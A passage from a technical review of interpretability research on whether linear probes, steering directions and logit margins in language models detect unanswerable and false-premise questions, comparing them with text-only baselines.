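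A probe trained on one dataset still worked on the other two, though less well. Slobodkin and colleagues conclude that it detects something more abstract than the quirks of one dataset. They compare it with a probe on the model's first layer, which scored only 15.1 to 48.4. But at that layer the token's vector contains no information from the question or passage. The comparison therefore shows that the signal comes from the context, but not whether it depends on meaning or wording.

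### What permission to abstain changes

The last column of the table shows the results when the prompt gave the model a way to decline. On SQuAD 2.0 and Natural Questions, the instruction was to reply "unanswerable" if the passage did not contain the answer, and on MuSiQue it was to reply "N/A" if there was no correct answer. F1 for the models' replies rose by 37 to 80 points. The probe's scores barely changed, except for OPT-IML on MuSiQue, where the probe rose from 75.5 to 84.9. This is what we would expect if the models had the information all along and were answering by default.

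Giving the models this permission lowered the quality of their answers to answerable questions, measured by word overlap with the correct answer, by an average of 8.3%. The largest drop was for OPT-IML on Natural Questions, from 78.9 to 63.0.

The wording of the instruction also mattered, and asking about the passage worked better than asking about the model's own knowledge. Slobodkin and colleagues compared three versions in preliminary tests, and "If you don't know the answer, reply IDK" gave the worst overall results for every model on every dataset. With Flan-T5-xxl on SQuAD 2.0, it scored 67.2 for answer quality across both kinds of question, compared with 89.4 for the version about the passage.

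These results also limit the claim that a probe detects more than the model reports. On SQuAD 2.0, when the models had permission to abstain, all three identified unanswerable questions slightly better in their replies than the probe did. The two methods scored similarly on Natural Questions, and the probe was clearly better for every model only on MuSiQue. Permission to abstain may be enough for the replies to match the probe when the model only has to check a passage. On CREPE, however, the probes scored higher even when Wagner asked the models directly about false premises.

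### Erasing the signal

To find out whether the model uses the information, Slobodkin and colleagues removed it. Their method changes a set of hidden states as little as possible while ensuring that no linear classifier can predict the label from them. They applied it to Flan-UL2 on SQuAD 2.0, at the last layer and only for the first step of the answer.

The model's F1 for declining unanswerable questions fell from 50.1 to 31.2. If it almost never declined an answerable question, it went from declining about a third of the unanswerable ones to fewer than a fifth. When Slobodkin and colleagues checked whether any of the three candidate replies admitted that the question was unanswerable, F1 fell from 65.4 to 32.7. Performance on answerable questions fell less, with the share of answers that exactly matched the correct one dropping from 87.1% to 82.0%.

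This is better evidence than any probe score that the model uses the signal, because removing the signal changed the model's behaviour as predicted. But it comes from one model and one dataset, and no unrelated direction was erased for comparison. Another problem is that the erasure was at the last layer, from which the model directly computes its next word. The erased information may therefore have been closer to "the next word is 'unanswerable'" than to a judgement about the question.

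### Building a direction that controls abstention

In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) instead looked in the middle of the model for a single direction that both separates answerable from unanswerable questions and affects whether the model abstains.

They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12B-IT, with the same three datasets plus RepLiQA. People wrote RepLiQA's documents for the dataset, and the documents don't appear on the web, so a model can't answer from memory. From each dataset they took 1,200 questions for training, 800 for validation and 2,000 for testing, half of them unanswerable. In every prompt, they told the model to reply "unanswerable" if the passage did not contain the answer.

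A chat model's input ends with a few fixed tokens that mark the end of the user's message and the start of the reply. At each of these positions in each layer, Lavi and colleagues first computed a candidate direction v by subtracting the mean activation for answerable questions from the mean for unanswerable ones.

They then chose among the candidates by steering. They added each candidate to the hidden state at its own layer and position, ran the rest of the model, and recorded the probability q that the reply would begin with "un", the first token of "unanswerable" in both models. A candidate's score is the average over K validation questions of the log-odds of that token:

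ψ = (1/K) Σ [log q − log(1 − q)]

For example, a candidate that gives "un" a probability of 0.2 on a question scores log(0.2/0.8) = −1.39, and one that gives it 0.6 scores log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. Lavi and colleagues kept the candidate with the highest average score. For Llama, the chosen candidate was always at layer 16 of 32 and the last position before the reply. For Gemma, it was at layer 26 or 27 of 48. The selection does not depend on how well a candidate separates answerable from unanswerable questions.

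To classify a new question, they project its hidden state onto the chosen direction, as in the earlier two-entry example, and compare the result with a threshold. They set the threshold on the validation questions by minimising

√[(1 − TPR)² + FPR²]

where TPR is the share of unanswerable questions that the detector flags and FPR is the share of answerable questions that it wrongly flags. A threshold with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2 has a distance of 0.28 from perfect performance. One with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.4 has a distance of 0.41, so the method would prefer the first.

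### How well the direction transfers

When training and test questions came from the same dataset, the direction did slightly worse than a logistic classifier trained on hidden states. Its average recall on unanswerable questions was 83.6% for Llama and 81.9% for Gemma, compared with 87.0% and 86.4% for the classifier. Both methods did better than the models' own replies, even though the prompt allowed the models to abstain.

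The order reversed on datasets that the detectors had not seen in training. The classifier's recall dropped by an average of 30.2%, but the direction's dropped by only 7.4%, probably because the direction is a difference of two averages and so is less able to fit patterns specific to its training set. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) also found in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* that the performance of answerability probes varied widely outside their training data.

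The direction's small drop is the best evidence that it captures a general property of unanswerable questions rather than one dataset's quirks. Lavi and colleagues also found that adding the scores of two directions from different layers and positions hardly improved the results, so one direction seems to capture most of what this method can find.

However, recall can stay high for a bad reason, because a detector that flags everything has a recall of 100%. The results for Llama show that this sometimes happened:

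| Direction from | Tested on | Threshold | Unanswerable questions flagged | Answerable questions correctly passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | MuSiQue | original | 97.9% | 16.4% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | MuSiQue | recalibrated | 76.7% | 77.2% |
| MuSiQue | SQuAD 2.0 | original | 18.5% | 99.6% |
| MuSiQue | SQuAD 2.0 | recalibrated | 78.1% | 87.0% |

With its original threshold, the SQuAD 2.0 direction flagged most MuSiQue questions as unanswerable, whether or not they had answers. The MuSiQue direction classified nearly all SQuAD 2.0 questions as answerable. Lavi and colleagues fixed both problems by keeping the direction and choosing a new threshold on validation questions from the new dataset. This raised the average F1 across all dataset pairs from 72.6 to 82.3.

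The direction ranks questions well on new datasets, but its scores shift up or down, so finding the right threshold requires labelled questions from the new setting. With the original thresholds, the direction was significantly more accurate than the classifier in 7 of 12 dataset pairs for each model. Recalibration raised this to 11 pairs for Llama and 10 for Gemma, but that comparison is less fair because Lavi and colleagues report no recalibrated version of the classifier.

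Some of the remaining errors have causes other than the direction. Lavi and colleagues examined 100 misclassified questions from SQuAD 2.0 and Natural Questions and judged that 26 had the wrong label. They attributed 53 to the direction itself and the rest to problems such as ungrammatical questions or missing context.

### Steering shows control over abstention

Lavi and colleagues then used the direction to change what the models wrote. They added it to the hidden state with strength α:

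h′ = h + α · v / ‖v‖

A positive α pushes the state towards the unanswerable side and a negative α pushes it towards the answerable side. Another model, GPT-4o mini, judged whether each reply was an abstention. These are the average abstention rates over all the datasets and both models:

| Strength α | Unanswerable questions | Answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.8% | 95.2% |
| −2 | 19.4% | 2.0% |

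The effect is large, and Lavi and colleagues rightly take it as strong evidence that the direction causally influences the decision to abstain. But at α = 2 the models declined questions whose answers were in the passage almost as often as they declined unanswerable ones, with a difference of only 1.6 percentage points.

Adding the direction produced abstentions on every kind of question, and two interpretations fit this result equally well. The direction might represent "this question has no answer", as a defender of the view could argue. Adding it to an answerable question would then give the model a false signal, which the model acts on. Or the direction might represent only the intention to write "unanswerable", whatever the reason. The experiment shows that the direction controls abstention, but not whether it also detects bad questions.

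The way Lavi and colleagues selected the direction makes the second interpretation harder to dismiss. They chose the direction because adding it made "unanswerable" more probable, and then tested steering on validation questions too, so a failure would have been surprising.

The evidence for detection therefore has to come from the classification results, which were obtained without altering the hidden state. In those results, the direction separates answerable from unanswerable questions, and it flags some unanswerable questions that the model goes on to answer. Combined with the steering results, this shows that one direction both carries information about answerability and can change the reply. It doesn't show that the model normally uses that information to decide whether to abstain. The results at α = −2 are slightly more informative, because shifting the hidden states for unanswerable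 questions towards the answerable side made the models answer most of them. But this also moves the state by a fixed amount and doesn't selectively remove whatever the model had computed about the question.

### The same directions on false-premise questions

None of these four datasets was designed around false premises, so Lavi and colleagues applied their directions to SelfAware and CREPE without retraining them. After recalibration, the directions scored 71.3 to 78.7 F1 on SelfAware but only 59.1 to 61.9 on CREPE. With the original thresholds, the CREPE scores were 35.6 to 46.0.

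Whether 60 is a good score depends on what a guesser would get, and that depends on two things Lavi and colleagues do not state for this test: the share of questions with false premises, and which version of F1 they used. F1 can be calculated for the false-premise questions alone, or for each class separately and then averaged, which gives macro-F1. The table shows what two kinds of guesser would score:

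| Measure | Guesser | Half have false premises | A quarter have false premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 for false-premise questions | Flags everything | 66.7 | 40.0 |
| F1 for false-premise questions | Flips a coin | 50.0 | 33.3 |
| Macro-F1 | Flags everything | 33.3 | 20.0 |
| Macro-F1 | Flips a coin | 50.0 | 46.7 |

If half the questions have false premises, a detector that flags every question has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or 66.7 out of 100. Every direction scored below that on CREPE. If a quarter of the questions have false premises, as in the full dataset that Yu and colleagues collected, the same detector scores 40, and the directions scored well above that.

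The score is most likely macro-F1 on a balanced sample, because Lavi and colleagues used both in their main experiments. A score of about 60 would then mean that the directions classified roughly three in five questions correctly, compared with half for random guessing, which is a real but weak signal.

These F1 scores can't be compared directly with the AUROC of 0.74 to 0.78 that Wagner's difference-of-means directions reached on CREPE, because F1 depends on the chosen threshold and the share of false-premise questions, while AUROC depends on neither. Suppose a detector flags 70% of false-premise questions and 30% of sound ones. If the two kinds are equally common, its precision is 70% and its F1 for false-premise questions is 70. If only a quarter of questions have false premises, its precision falls to 44% and its F1 to 54, although the detector and its AUROC are the same. The training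 data also differed, since Wagner's directions came from labelled CREPE questions and Lavi and colleagues' came from questions about passages.

That difference in training may explain much of the weak result. In all four of Lavi and colleagues' training datasets, a question is unanswerable because its passage doesn't contain the answer. A direction trained on them could track a mismatch between question and passage, which would transfer well among those datasets but be of little use on a forum question with no passage. The better scores on SelfAware are some evidence against such a narrow signal, but SelfAware's two classes differ so much in wording that counting words separates them fairly well.

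Lavi and colleagues steered models only on the passage datasets, and Wagner did no steering, so neither showed that moving a hidden state along such a direction makes a model challenge a false premise.

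## The view that the probe reads the question, not the model's knowledge

A probe can separate false-premise questions from sound ones even if the model does not represent their premises as false. The hidden state at the end of a question carries information about its wording, topic and genre, which the model needs to write a reply. Training a probe means searching for anything that differs between the two classes. If people phrase false-premise questions differently, or ask them mostly about certain subjects, the probe can tell the classes apart by that difference alone.

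The difference needn't be large. Suppose that 40% of false-premise questions contained the phrase "how come" and only 20% of sound ones did. If we paired false-premise questions with sound ones at random, a detector that looked only for this phrase would flag just the false-premise question in 32% of pairs and just the sound one in 12%. The other 56% would be ties, which count as half, giving an AUROC of 0.32 + 0.28 = 0.60. These percentages are invented, but a real word-counting classifier gets almost the same score on CREPE.

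### How much word counts recover

Wagner built this surface baseline by sorting the words of each question into a fixed number of slots, counting the words in each slot, and training a logistic regression on the counts.

On SelfAware it scores 0.87, compared with 0.97 to 0.99 for the probes. SelfAware's two classes differ in subject, so a classifier that can tell philosophy from trivia will do well. Wagner concludes that most of the signal in SelfAware is available in the text, and that the probe scores there don't show a clean internal representation of answerability.

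CREPE is a better test because its questions with and without false premises come from the same forum. A word-count classifier scores only 0.59 there, while logistic probes score about 0.7 and difference-of-means directions score slightly higher. The probes may be detecting something beyond wording, but the gap doesn't establish this, because the word-count classifier is weak and a stronger one might score higher using the text alone.

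A better text classifier would probably find more than one that uses only word counts. A word-count classifier can't distinguish "Why do dogs chase cats?" from "Why do cats chase dogs?" With about 500 training questions, most words appear too rarely for it to learn what they indicate, and it treats "doctor" and "physician" as unrelated words. A hidden state reflects word order and meaning, so a probe could beat word counts just by picking up differences in phrasing that they miss.

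Yu and colleagues trained a stronger classifier when they introduced CREPE. They trained RoBERTa, an older language model often used for classifying text, on the 3,462 labelled training questions, without the forum comments or other evidence. It reached a macro-F1 of 66.9 on the test set, compared with 47.8 for random labels and 42.9 for labelling every question as free of false premises.

Macro-F1 and AUROC are different measures, but a rough conversion is possible. Assume that the classifier's scores form a bell curve of the same width for each class, with the two averages one standard deviation apart. A threshold 0.9 standard deviations above the sound average would flag 54% of false-premise questions and 18% of sound ones. Out of 1,000 questions, a quarter of them with false premises, this gives 135 correct flags, 115 misses, 138 false alarms and 612 sound questions correctly passed.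 The F1 is then 51.6 for false-premise questions and 82.9 for sound ones, which averages to 67.2. The AUROC for two such curves is

Φ(1/√2) = 0.76

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. On these assumptions, the question-only classifier has an AUROC of about 0.76, within the range of Wagner's difference-of-means directions and above all of the logistic probes.

The comparison is loose because Yu and colleagues had about seven times as many training questions as Wagner, and Wagner left out long questions. RoBERTa may also have learned some of the relevant facts in pretraining. Yu and colleagues, however, attribute its score to "bias in the question distribution", and another of their results also suggests this. When they gave a similar classifier retrieved Wikipedia passages along with the question, it scored 66.3, no better than with the question alone. They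 blame poor retrieval for this, but it does mean the question-only score didn't depend on having evidence to check.

Repeated questions don't explain the result either. When Yu and colleagues gave each test question the label of the most similar training question, the score was only 54.1.

A more likely cue is the asker's confusion. One CREPE asker wants to know why people don't get badly burned in saunas if water has to be 100 degrees to become steam. Another wants to know how any action can happen if every action has an equal and opposite reaction. Both are confused because two of their beliefs seem to conflict, and such conflicts often arise because one of the beliefs is false. A classifier could therefore beat chance by recognising a confused tone, without using any knowledge of water's boiling point or Newton's laws. Nobody has measured how much of the CREPE signal comes from this cue.

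### Random labels

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the best-known control for probes. Hewitt and Liang studied probes that identify parts of speech and worried that a powerful probe could learn almost any labelling. In their control task, each word gets a random label and keeps it wherever it appears, so a probe can only succeed by memorising words. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that labels 95% of words correctly on the real task and 70% on the control has a selectivity of 25 points. Linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy, which is one argument for using them.

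Later work questioned what Hewitt and Liang's control task measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the best possible model for such a task only memorises, so the task has little in common with natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task dropped sharply when the hidden states came from a model with random weights. The control score therefore depends on the hidden states as well as the probe, although Hewitt and Liang meant it to measure the probe alone.

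Random labels are a weak control for false-premise questions. Few questions appear twice, so memorising random training labels does not help with the test questions, and the control AUROC should be close to 0.5. A score near 0.5 rules out a lucky fit to the training set, but testing on new questions already does that.

The control also can't rule out surface cues, because shuffling the labels breaks their connection with wording as well as with truth. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) gives an example from research on whether models can tell that they are being tested. A word-count classifier separated the two classes of prompts in a standard dataset with an AUROC of 0.993, but averaged only 0.515 when the labels were shuffled. This classifier is highly selective by Hewitt and Liang's measure, even though it has no access to any model's hidden states.

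*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying models' internals, treats high selectivity as a sign that the hidden states encode the property of interest. That conclusion is too strong when the classes also differ in wording, because the hidden states could encode the wording instead.

Shuffling labels within groups is more informative. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used this method because some positions in the model's reasoning had higher success rates than others, so its probes could have scored well just by detecting a hidden state's position. It shuffled labels only among states at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate. All 50 of the main probes still beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen2.5 7B, so position alone could not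 explain their results.

A similar control on CREPE would shuffle the labels within each topic, or among questions that begin the same way. If a probe did no better with the real labels than with the shuffled ones, topic or phrasing would be enough to explain its score. Wagner did not run this control, which would rule out only the cues that the experimenter thought to group by.

### Stronger text classifiers

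Comparing the probe with the best available text classifier is a more direct test. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) did this for probes that predict whether a reasoning model has solved a hard maths problem. A text classifier built from many small decision trees used only eleven features of the written reasoning, such as the number and length of its sentences. It scored 0.78 for a 4B model and 0.77 for an 8B model, while the probe scored 0.81 for both. A logistic regression on the same features did worse, so using it as the only baseline would have exaggerated the probe's advantage.

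Subhnil and colleagues decided in advance that a probe must beat the strongest baseline by at least 0.05 to count as using information in the hidden states. Their probe missed this margin for both models. Wagner's probes beat word counts by 0.10 to 0.19, but they don't beat the estimated 0.76 for RoBERTa by 0.05.

Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, also found that a strong text classifier could match a probe. On logic puzzles, a probe that used the first 48 tokens of a model's reasoning predicted whether its answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, while the model's token probabilities gave only 0.515. But a separate language model trained to make the same prediction from the text of those tokens did about as well. Much of the information was therefore in the visible text, so the large gap between the probe and the token probabilities did not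 show that it was hidden.

Models answer hard questions wrong more often, so a probe can score well by recognising difficulty. To remove this advantage, Kirin compared a right and a wrong answer to the same question, and the probe scored the right one higher in 74% of 73 pairs. For false premises, it would be useful to compare the two questions in each FalseQA pair in the same way, since they mostly share a topic and style.

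However, a strong text classifier that performs as well as the probe does not prove that the probe relies on shallow cues. Such classifiers are usually language models themselves, and one that has learned that power plants don't store current could be using that fact. A classifier based on word counts has no such facts to use, but it misses much of the wording that a large text encoder captures. If a large encoder matches the probe, the signal isn't specific to the model under study, but it could still come from either phrasing or common knowledge.

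### Misleading wording

Another way to test for surface cues is to write questions whose wording suggests the wrong label. Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) did this in *Structured but Silent*, but they studied what a model would need to carry out a request. Each request had three yes-or-no labels for whether it needs outside information, whether it needs processing such as arithmetic, and whether it changes something, such as a booking.

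They trained probes and text classifiers on the same 1,600 requests and tested them on 220 misleading ones. In one of these, the user states that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables and asks how many it lists. The title suggests that the model must look up live data, but the answer is already in the request. The text classifiers used word counts, short sequences of words and characters, or E5, a model that converts sentences into vectors. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

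| Method | Ordinary requests, all three labels right | Misleading requests, all three labels right | Misleading requests, targeted label right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes | 94.0% | 60.5% | 79.1% |
| Text classifiers | 83.3–86.0% | 35.9–38.6% | 61.8–62.3% |
| Asking the model | 68.0% | not tested | not tested |

Misleading wording hurt the text classifiers more than the probes. The probes' lead in getting all three labels right grew from 8–11 percentage points to 22–25, and results were similar for the other three models. This is good evidence that hidden states contain information about a request's meaning that these text classifiers could not extract.

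But the probes' accuracy also fell by about a third on the misleading requests, which suggests that much of their success on ordinary requests depends on typical wording. GPT-5 wrote the misleading requests and another language model checked them, so Choo and colleagues describe the test as a targeted stress test, not a full measure of robustness.

The result applies only partly to false premises. Whether a request needs arithmetic depends almost entirely on what the request says, but whether a premise is false depends on facts about the world. A probe could pass Choo and colleagues' test by detecting what the request means, without any check against those facts. The corresponding test for false premises would need absurd-sounding questions with true premises, such as why wombats produce cube-shaped droppings, and ordinary-sounding questions with false premises.

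The table also shows why a probe's lead over self-report is weak evidence of hidden knowledge. On ordinary requests, each of the three text classifiers got all three labels right at least 83% of the time. The four models that Choo and colleagues tested did so for 54% to 69% of requests when asked, even with a written explanation of the labels and four examples. One of the classifiers only counts words, so its lead can't come from access to something the model knows but doesn't report. It did better because it had learned from 1,600 labelled examples how these labels go with these requests. Wagner's probes had a similar advantage on CREPE, where they learned from about 500 labelled questions, while the model was given none for its self-reports.

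### Another model's hidden states

If a probe reads something specific to a model, it should do worse when trained on another model's hidden states for the same questions. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus* with probes that predict whether a model will answer a question correctly. They used Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, plus an 8B model designed only to turn text into vectors. For each target model, they trained one probe on its own hidden states and others on the other models' hidden states. The labels were always whether the target model answered each question correctly.

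On the full test sets, a model's own hidden states gave no general advantage. Gemma's hidden states beat the best alternative by about 0.02 AUROC on the three factual datasets, but Llama's and Qwen's did not. None of the three models had an advantage in maths.

Ashuach and colleagues suspected that this result hid a real difference. Any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so signs that Gemma would succeed also helped predict whether Llama would. They therefore tested the probes, without retraining them, only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong.

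On these questions, a model's own hidden states did better than the best alternative in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset, by 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC. They still had no advantage in maths. The factual advantage was close to zero in the early layers and became reliable from about layer 10 to 15, which fits the idea that the later layers reflect what a particular model has recalled. The advantage was small even in the largest case, Gemma on the trivia dataset TriviaQA, where the reported figures imply an average AUROC of about 0.53 with Gemma's own hidden states and 0.50 with the best alternative.

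In a further experiment, Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to its names and nouns, listed these after the words "This text discusses", and trained new probes on the hidden states for the resulting sentence. On the three factual datasets, the new probes kept 54%, 75% and 74% of the original probes' above-chance performance. Much of the signal therefore came from which things a question mentions, and possibly from how familiar they are to the model, rather than from what the question asks about them.

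The same test would be harder to interpret for false premises, because whether China joined the EU doesn't depend on the model, while whether Llama will answer correctly does. If two models both know that China didn't join, the hidden states of both could encode that the premise is false, and a probe would then work equally well on either. So a tie between models wouldn't show that the probe reads only the question. A clear advantage for a model's own hidden states would be informative only if the labels recorded whether that model knows the fact that contradicts the premise. The view in this section predicts that such knowledge makes no difference to the probe's score.

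Comparing models of different sizes is a rough substitute, since larger models generally know more. On CREPE, the scores of Wagner's logistic probes differ by at most 0.04 across the five models. Probes trained to predict whether a SelfAware answer will be right score 0.59–0.64 on the two smallest models and 0.80–0.88 on the other three. The false-premise signal barely grows with size, as we would expect if it came mostly from the wording. But the evidence is thin, because there are only five models, each CREPE score is uncertain by about ±0.05, and errors in CREPE's labels limit how high any probe can score.

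### A direction can depend on the wording

Trends with model size can be misleading for another reason. Noël studied difference-of-means directions for evaluation awareness, meaning whether a model represents that it is being tested. Researchers build these directions from prompts that announce a test and prompts that look like ordinary use. Noël wrote six versions of each framing, paired them in all 36 ways, and put the same task text inside every version.

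Two directions built from the same pair of framings but different tasks were almost identical (cosine 0.9995), while directions built from different pairs of framings had an average cosine of only 0.375. In four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between the score and model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 depending on the framing. The direction largely reflected how the experimenter had phrased the prompts, even though it looked like a stable measure of one concept.

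Noël also compared published scores with those of directions that carried no information about testing, made from the same prompts with the labels randomly swapped. These directions reached 70% to 116% of the published scores, partly because the scoring method takes the best layer and counts any AUROC above or below 0.5, so even a meaningless direction gets some credit. Wagner avoided this problem by choosing the layer on separate questions and counting only correct rankings as successes.

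Wording could still affect Wagner's directions, but through the questions more than the instruction. Wagner gave the same instruction with every question, so subtracting the average for sound questions from the average for false-premise ones should largely cancel its effect. Typical differences in how people phrase the two kinds of question would remain and become part of the direction, as the experimenter's framing did in Noël's study. A direction built from CREPE could therefore partly reflect how confused people write on the one forum its questions come from.

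### Transfer from SelfAware to forum questions

The best reply to this view is that some of the signal survives a change of dataset. Wagner took probes trained on SelfAware and tested them on CREPE without retraining. A probe that had only learned SelfAware's vocabulary should fail on forum questions about saunas and power plants. These are the AUROC scores on CREPE:

| Model | Probe trained on SelfAware | Logistic probe trained on CREPE |
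|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.70 | 0.71 |

The transferred probes score only 0.01 to 0.06 lower, even though they learned from at most 300 SelfAware questions and SelfAware has no category for false premises. Wagner takes this as evidence of a shared answerability component that goes beyond the surface features of any one dataset. The scores are clearly above chance for all five models, so the probes must be detecting something the two datasets share.

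Even if the two datasets don't share a vocabulary, the feature they share could still be style or topic. SelfAware's unanswerable questions tend to be open-ended or speculative, while the answerable ones mostly ask for a specific fact. A probe could learn that distinction and then, on CREPE, rate puzzled "how come" questions as more likely to be unanswerable than practical questions about how something works. If puzzled questions have false premises more often, the probe would score above 0.5 without detecting any false premises.

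One could test this explanation by training a text classifier on SelfAware and testing it on CREPE, but Wagner does not report such a test. The 0.59 for word counts is not such a test, because that classifier learned from CREPE questions. A sentence encoder such as E5 would be a fairer comparison than word counts, because it can recognise an open-ended or puzzled-sounding question whatever its vocabulary, while word counts depend on the two datasets using the same words. If the encoder also scored around 0.66, the transfer result would be no evidence of anything beyond style and topic, but a score close to 0.5 would make the style explanation much less plausible.

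Wagner ran one transfer test that holds style constant. It uses ordinary factual questions written from fixed templates, half about well-known countries and half about invented ones. With Gemma 2 2B, the only model tested, the probe trained on SelfAware scored 0.76 on these questions, and a probe trained on them scored 0.64 on SelfAware. Genre and phrasing can't explain the 0.76 score, because the questions about well-known and invented countries use the same templates.

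However, only the country's name differs between the classes in these templates, so the probe may simply be reacting to a name absent from the model's training data. The model's answer confidence did even better than the probe on these questions, with an AUROC of 0.90, although it is near chance on CREPE. Wagner attributes this to the model being less confident when it recognises a name as fictional, whereas it answers questions with ordinary false premises fluently.

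## The view that the output already contains the information

On Wagner's questions about invented countries, answer confidence worked better than the probe, so flagging them did not require hidden states. The third explanation of the probe's lead on CREPE extends this idea to harder questions. It holds that the probabilities a model gives to its possible replies usually contain the information, and that people miss it because they look only at the reply the model prints.

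Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) make the best case for this view in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* They conclude that most of what earlier researchers called hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities, though they tested only models of up to 8B parameters on artificial problems.

### A model that always answers YES

Their main experiment used Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model from Alibaba. Each prompt listed some premises and a candidate conclusion, then asked whether the conclusion followed, allowing only YES or NO as an answer. The 600 problems were made from 30 patterns of argument written out in 20 subject areas. Each problem appeared once with its true conclusion and once with a false one that differed by a single change of meaning, usually a negation. Some false conclusions used the same words as the true ones in a different order.

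The model answered YES all 1,200 times, so its accuracy was 50%. Reversing the order of the two options in the prompt did not change its answers. But a linear probe on its hidden states separated true conclusions from false ones with an AUROC of 0.964, even on argument patterns that were not in the probe's training data.

To find out where the information was lost, Villuri and colleagues looked at the step just before the model chooses a word. A model computes a score, called a logit, for every token it could write next. The logit margin is the difference between the logits of the two answers:

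m = z_YES − z_NO = u·h

Each logit is a weighted sum of the entries of the final hidden state h, so the margin is one too, and u holds the difference between the two sets of weights. The margin is therefore a kind of linear probe that comes with the model and needs no labelled examples. It also fixes how the model divides its probability between the two answers:

p_YES / (p_YES + p_NO) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

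With a margin of 3, for example, YES gets about 95% of the combined probability. The model prints YES whenever the margin is above zero.

The margin of YES over NO ranked true conclusions above false ones with an AUROC of 0.887, so most of the information had reached the output. However, every margin was positive, with an average 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so the model answered YES even when the conclusion was false.

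Villuri and colleagues fixed this by moving the threshold, τ. They fitted it on 29 patterns of argument and tested it on the thirtieth, repeating this for each pattern. The fitted value was about 2.93, which means accepting a YES only when it has at least 95% of the combined probability of YES and NO. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Placing the threshold at the median margin worked equally well and required no labels, only the knowledge that half the conclusions were true.

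Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect. The average margin moved from 4.64 standard deviations above the threshold to 0.01, and accuracy rose to 82%. The ranking hardly improved, with AUROC rising from 0.880 to 0.893. In this task, the examples mainly corrected the model's bias towards YES and taught it little about which conclusions follow.

The larger models in the same family had less to repair:

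| | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of printed replies | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| AUROC of logit margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Accuracy with fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

The 8B model did worse than the 4B one because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO. The probe's lead over the margin shrank from 0.076 in the smallest model to about 0.01 in the other two. But on the 82 trials that the 4B model got wrong, a probe still gave the right verdict 63% of the time.

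Thresholds also explained why small changes to a prompt had large effects. Villuri and colleagues tested 90 combinations of model, wording, answer labels and option order, across five models from three families. Accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero (rank correlation −0.93), while the AUROC of the margin varied far less.

Much of the probe's signal had little to do with logic. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises from the prompt, a probe still scored 0.817, because a negated sentence often sounds implausible on its own. The exception was conclusions that swapped two roles, such as who did what to whom. Removing the premises cut the score on these from 0.915 to 0.592, so the model must have used the premises.

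### Misplaced, concealed and absent verdicts

When a model's replies are no better than chance, comparing the probe with the margin can distinguish three situations:

| Situation | Logit margin | Probe | What could recover the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaced threshold | Ranks well | Ranks well | A new threshold or worked examples |
| Concealed verdict | Near chance | Ranks well | Access to hidden states |
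| Absent verdict | Near chance | Near chance | Nothing, because a linear probe finds no verdict to recover |

The logic task is mostly a case of a misplaced threshold. To test whether the comparison could also produce the third result, an absent verdict, Villuri and colleagues described an ant's moves on a grid and asked whether it had ended at a given position. The wrong positions were the true endpoints of other paths, so the position alone could not reveal the label. Qwen3 0.6B again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin scored 0.54 and the probe 0.58, which is close to an absent verdict. On paths of two or three moves, the margin scored 0.59 and the probe 0.70.

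Changing the threshold can't fix a margin that ranks questions in the wrong order. When the prompt used the arbitrary letters A and B instead of YES and NO, the 4B model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03 under one option order. This means it ranked nearly every pair backwards, apparently because the model had matched the letters to the wrong verdicts.

Evidence that a model's hidden states can contain a verdict its output conceals comes mainly from other tasks. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trained one probe to identify the correct option and another to predict the option the model would choose. The second probe was often more than 90% accurate, and the two frequently pointed to different options, so the hidden states carried both the right answer and the model's wrong one. But if the model's choices are less accurate than the first probe,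 that doesn't by itself establish concealment, because a general preference for one option, such as A, would also lower the model's accuracy.

### Why a new threshold would not fix the premise check

The diagnosis applies to false premises because the premise check is also a yes-or-no question. Its score is the share of probability that goes to one of the two answers. That share always rises or falls with the logit margin, so the score and the margin have the same AUROC. On CREPE questions, the premise check has an AUROC of at most 0.67, while the difference-of-means directions score 0.74 to 0.78. AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so a misplaced threshold cannot be the only reason for the gap.

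A misplaced threshold helps explain why the models Wagner tested called most questions sound. Qwen2.5 7B's "no false premise" scores averaged 0.93 on sound questions and 0.84 on false-premise ones. A threshold closer to 0.9 would flag many more false premises, but also many sound questions.

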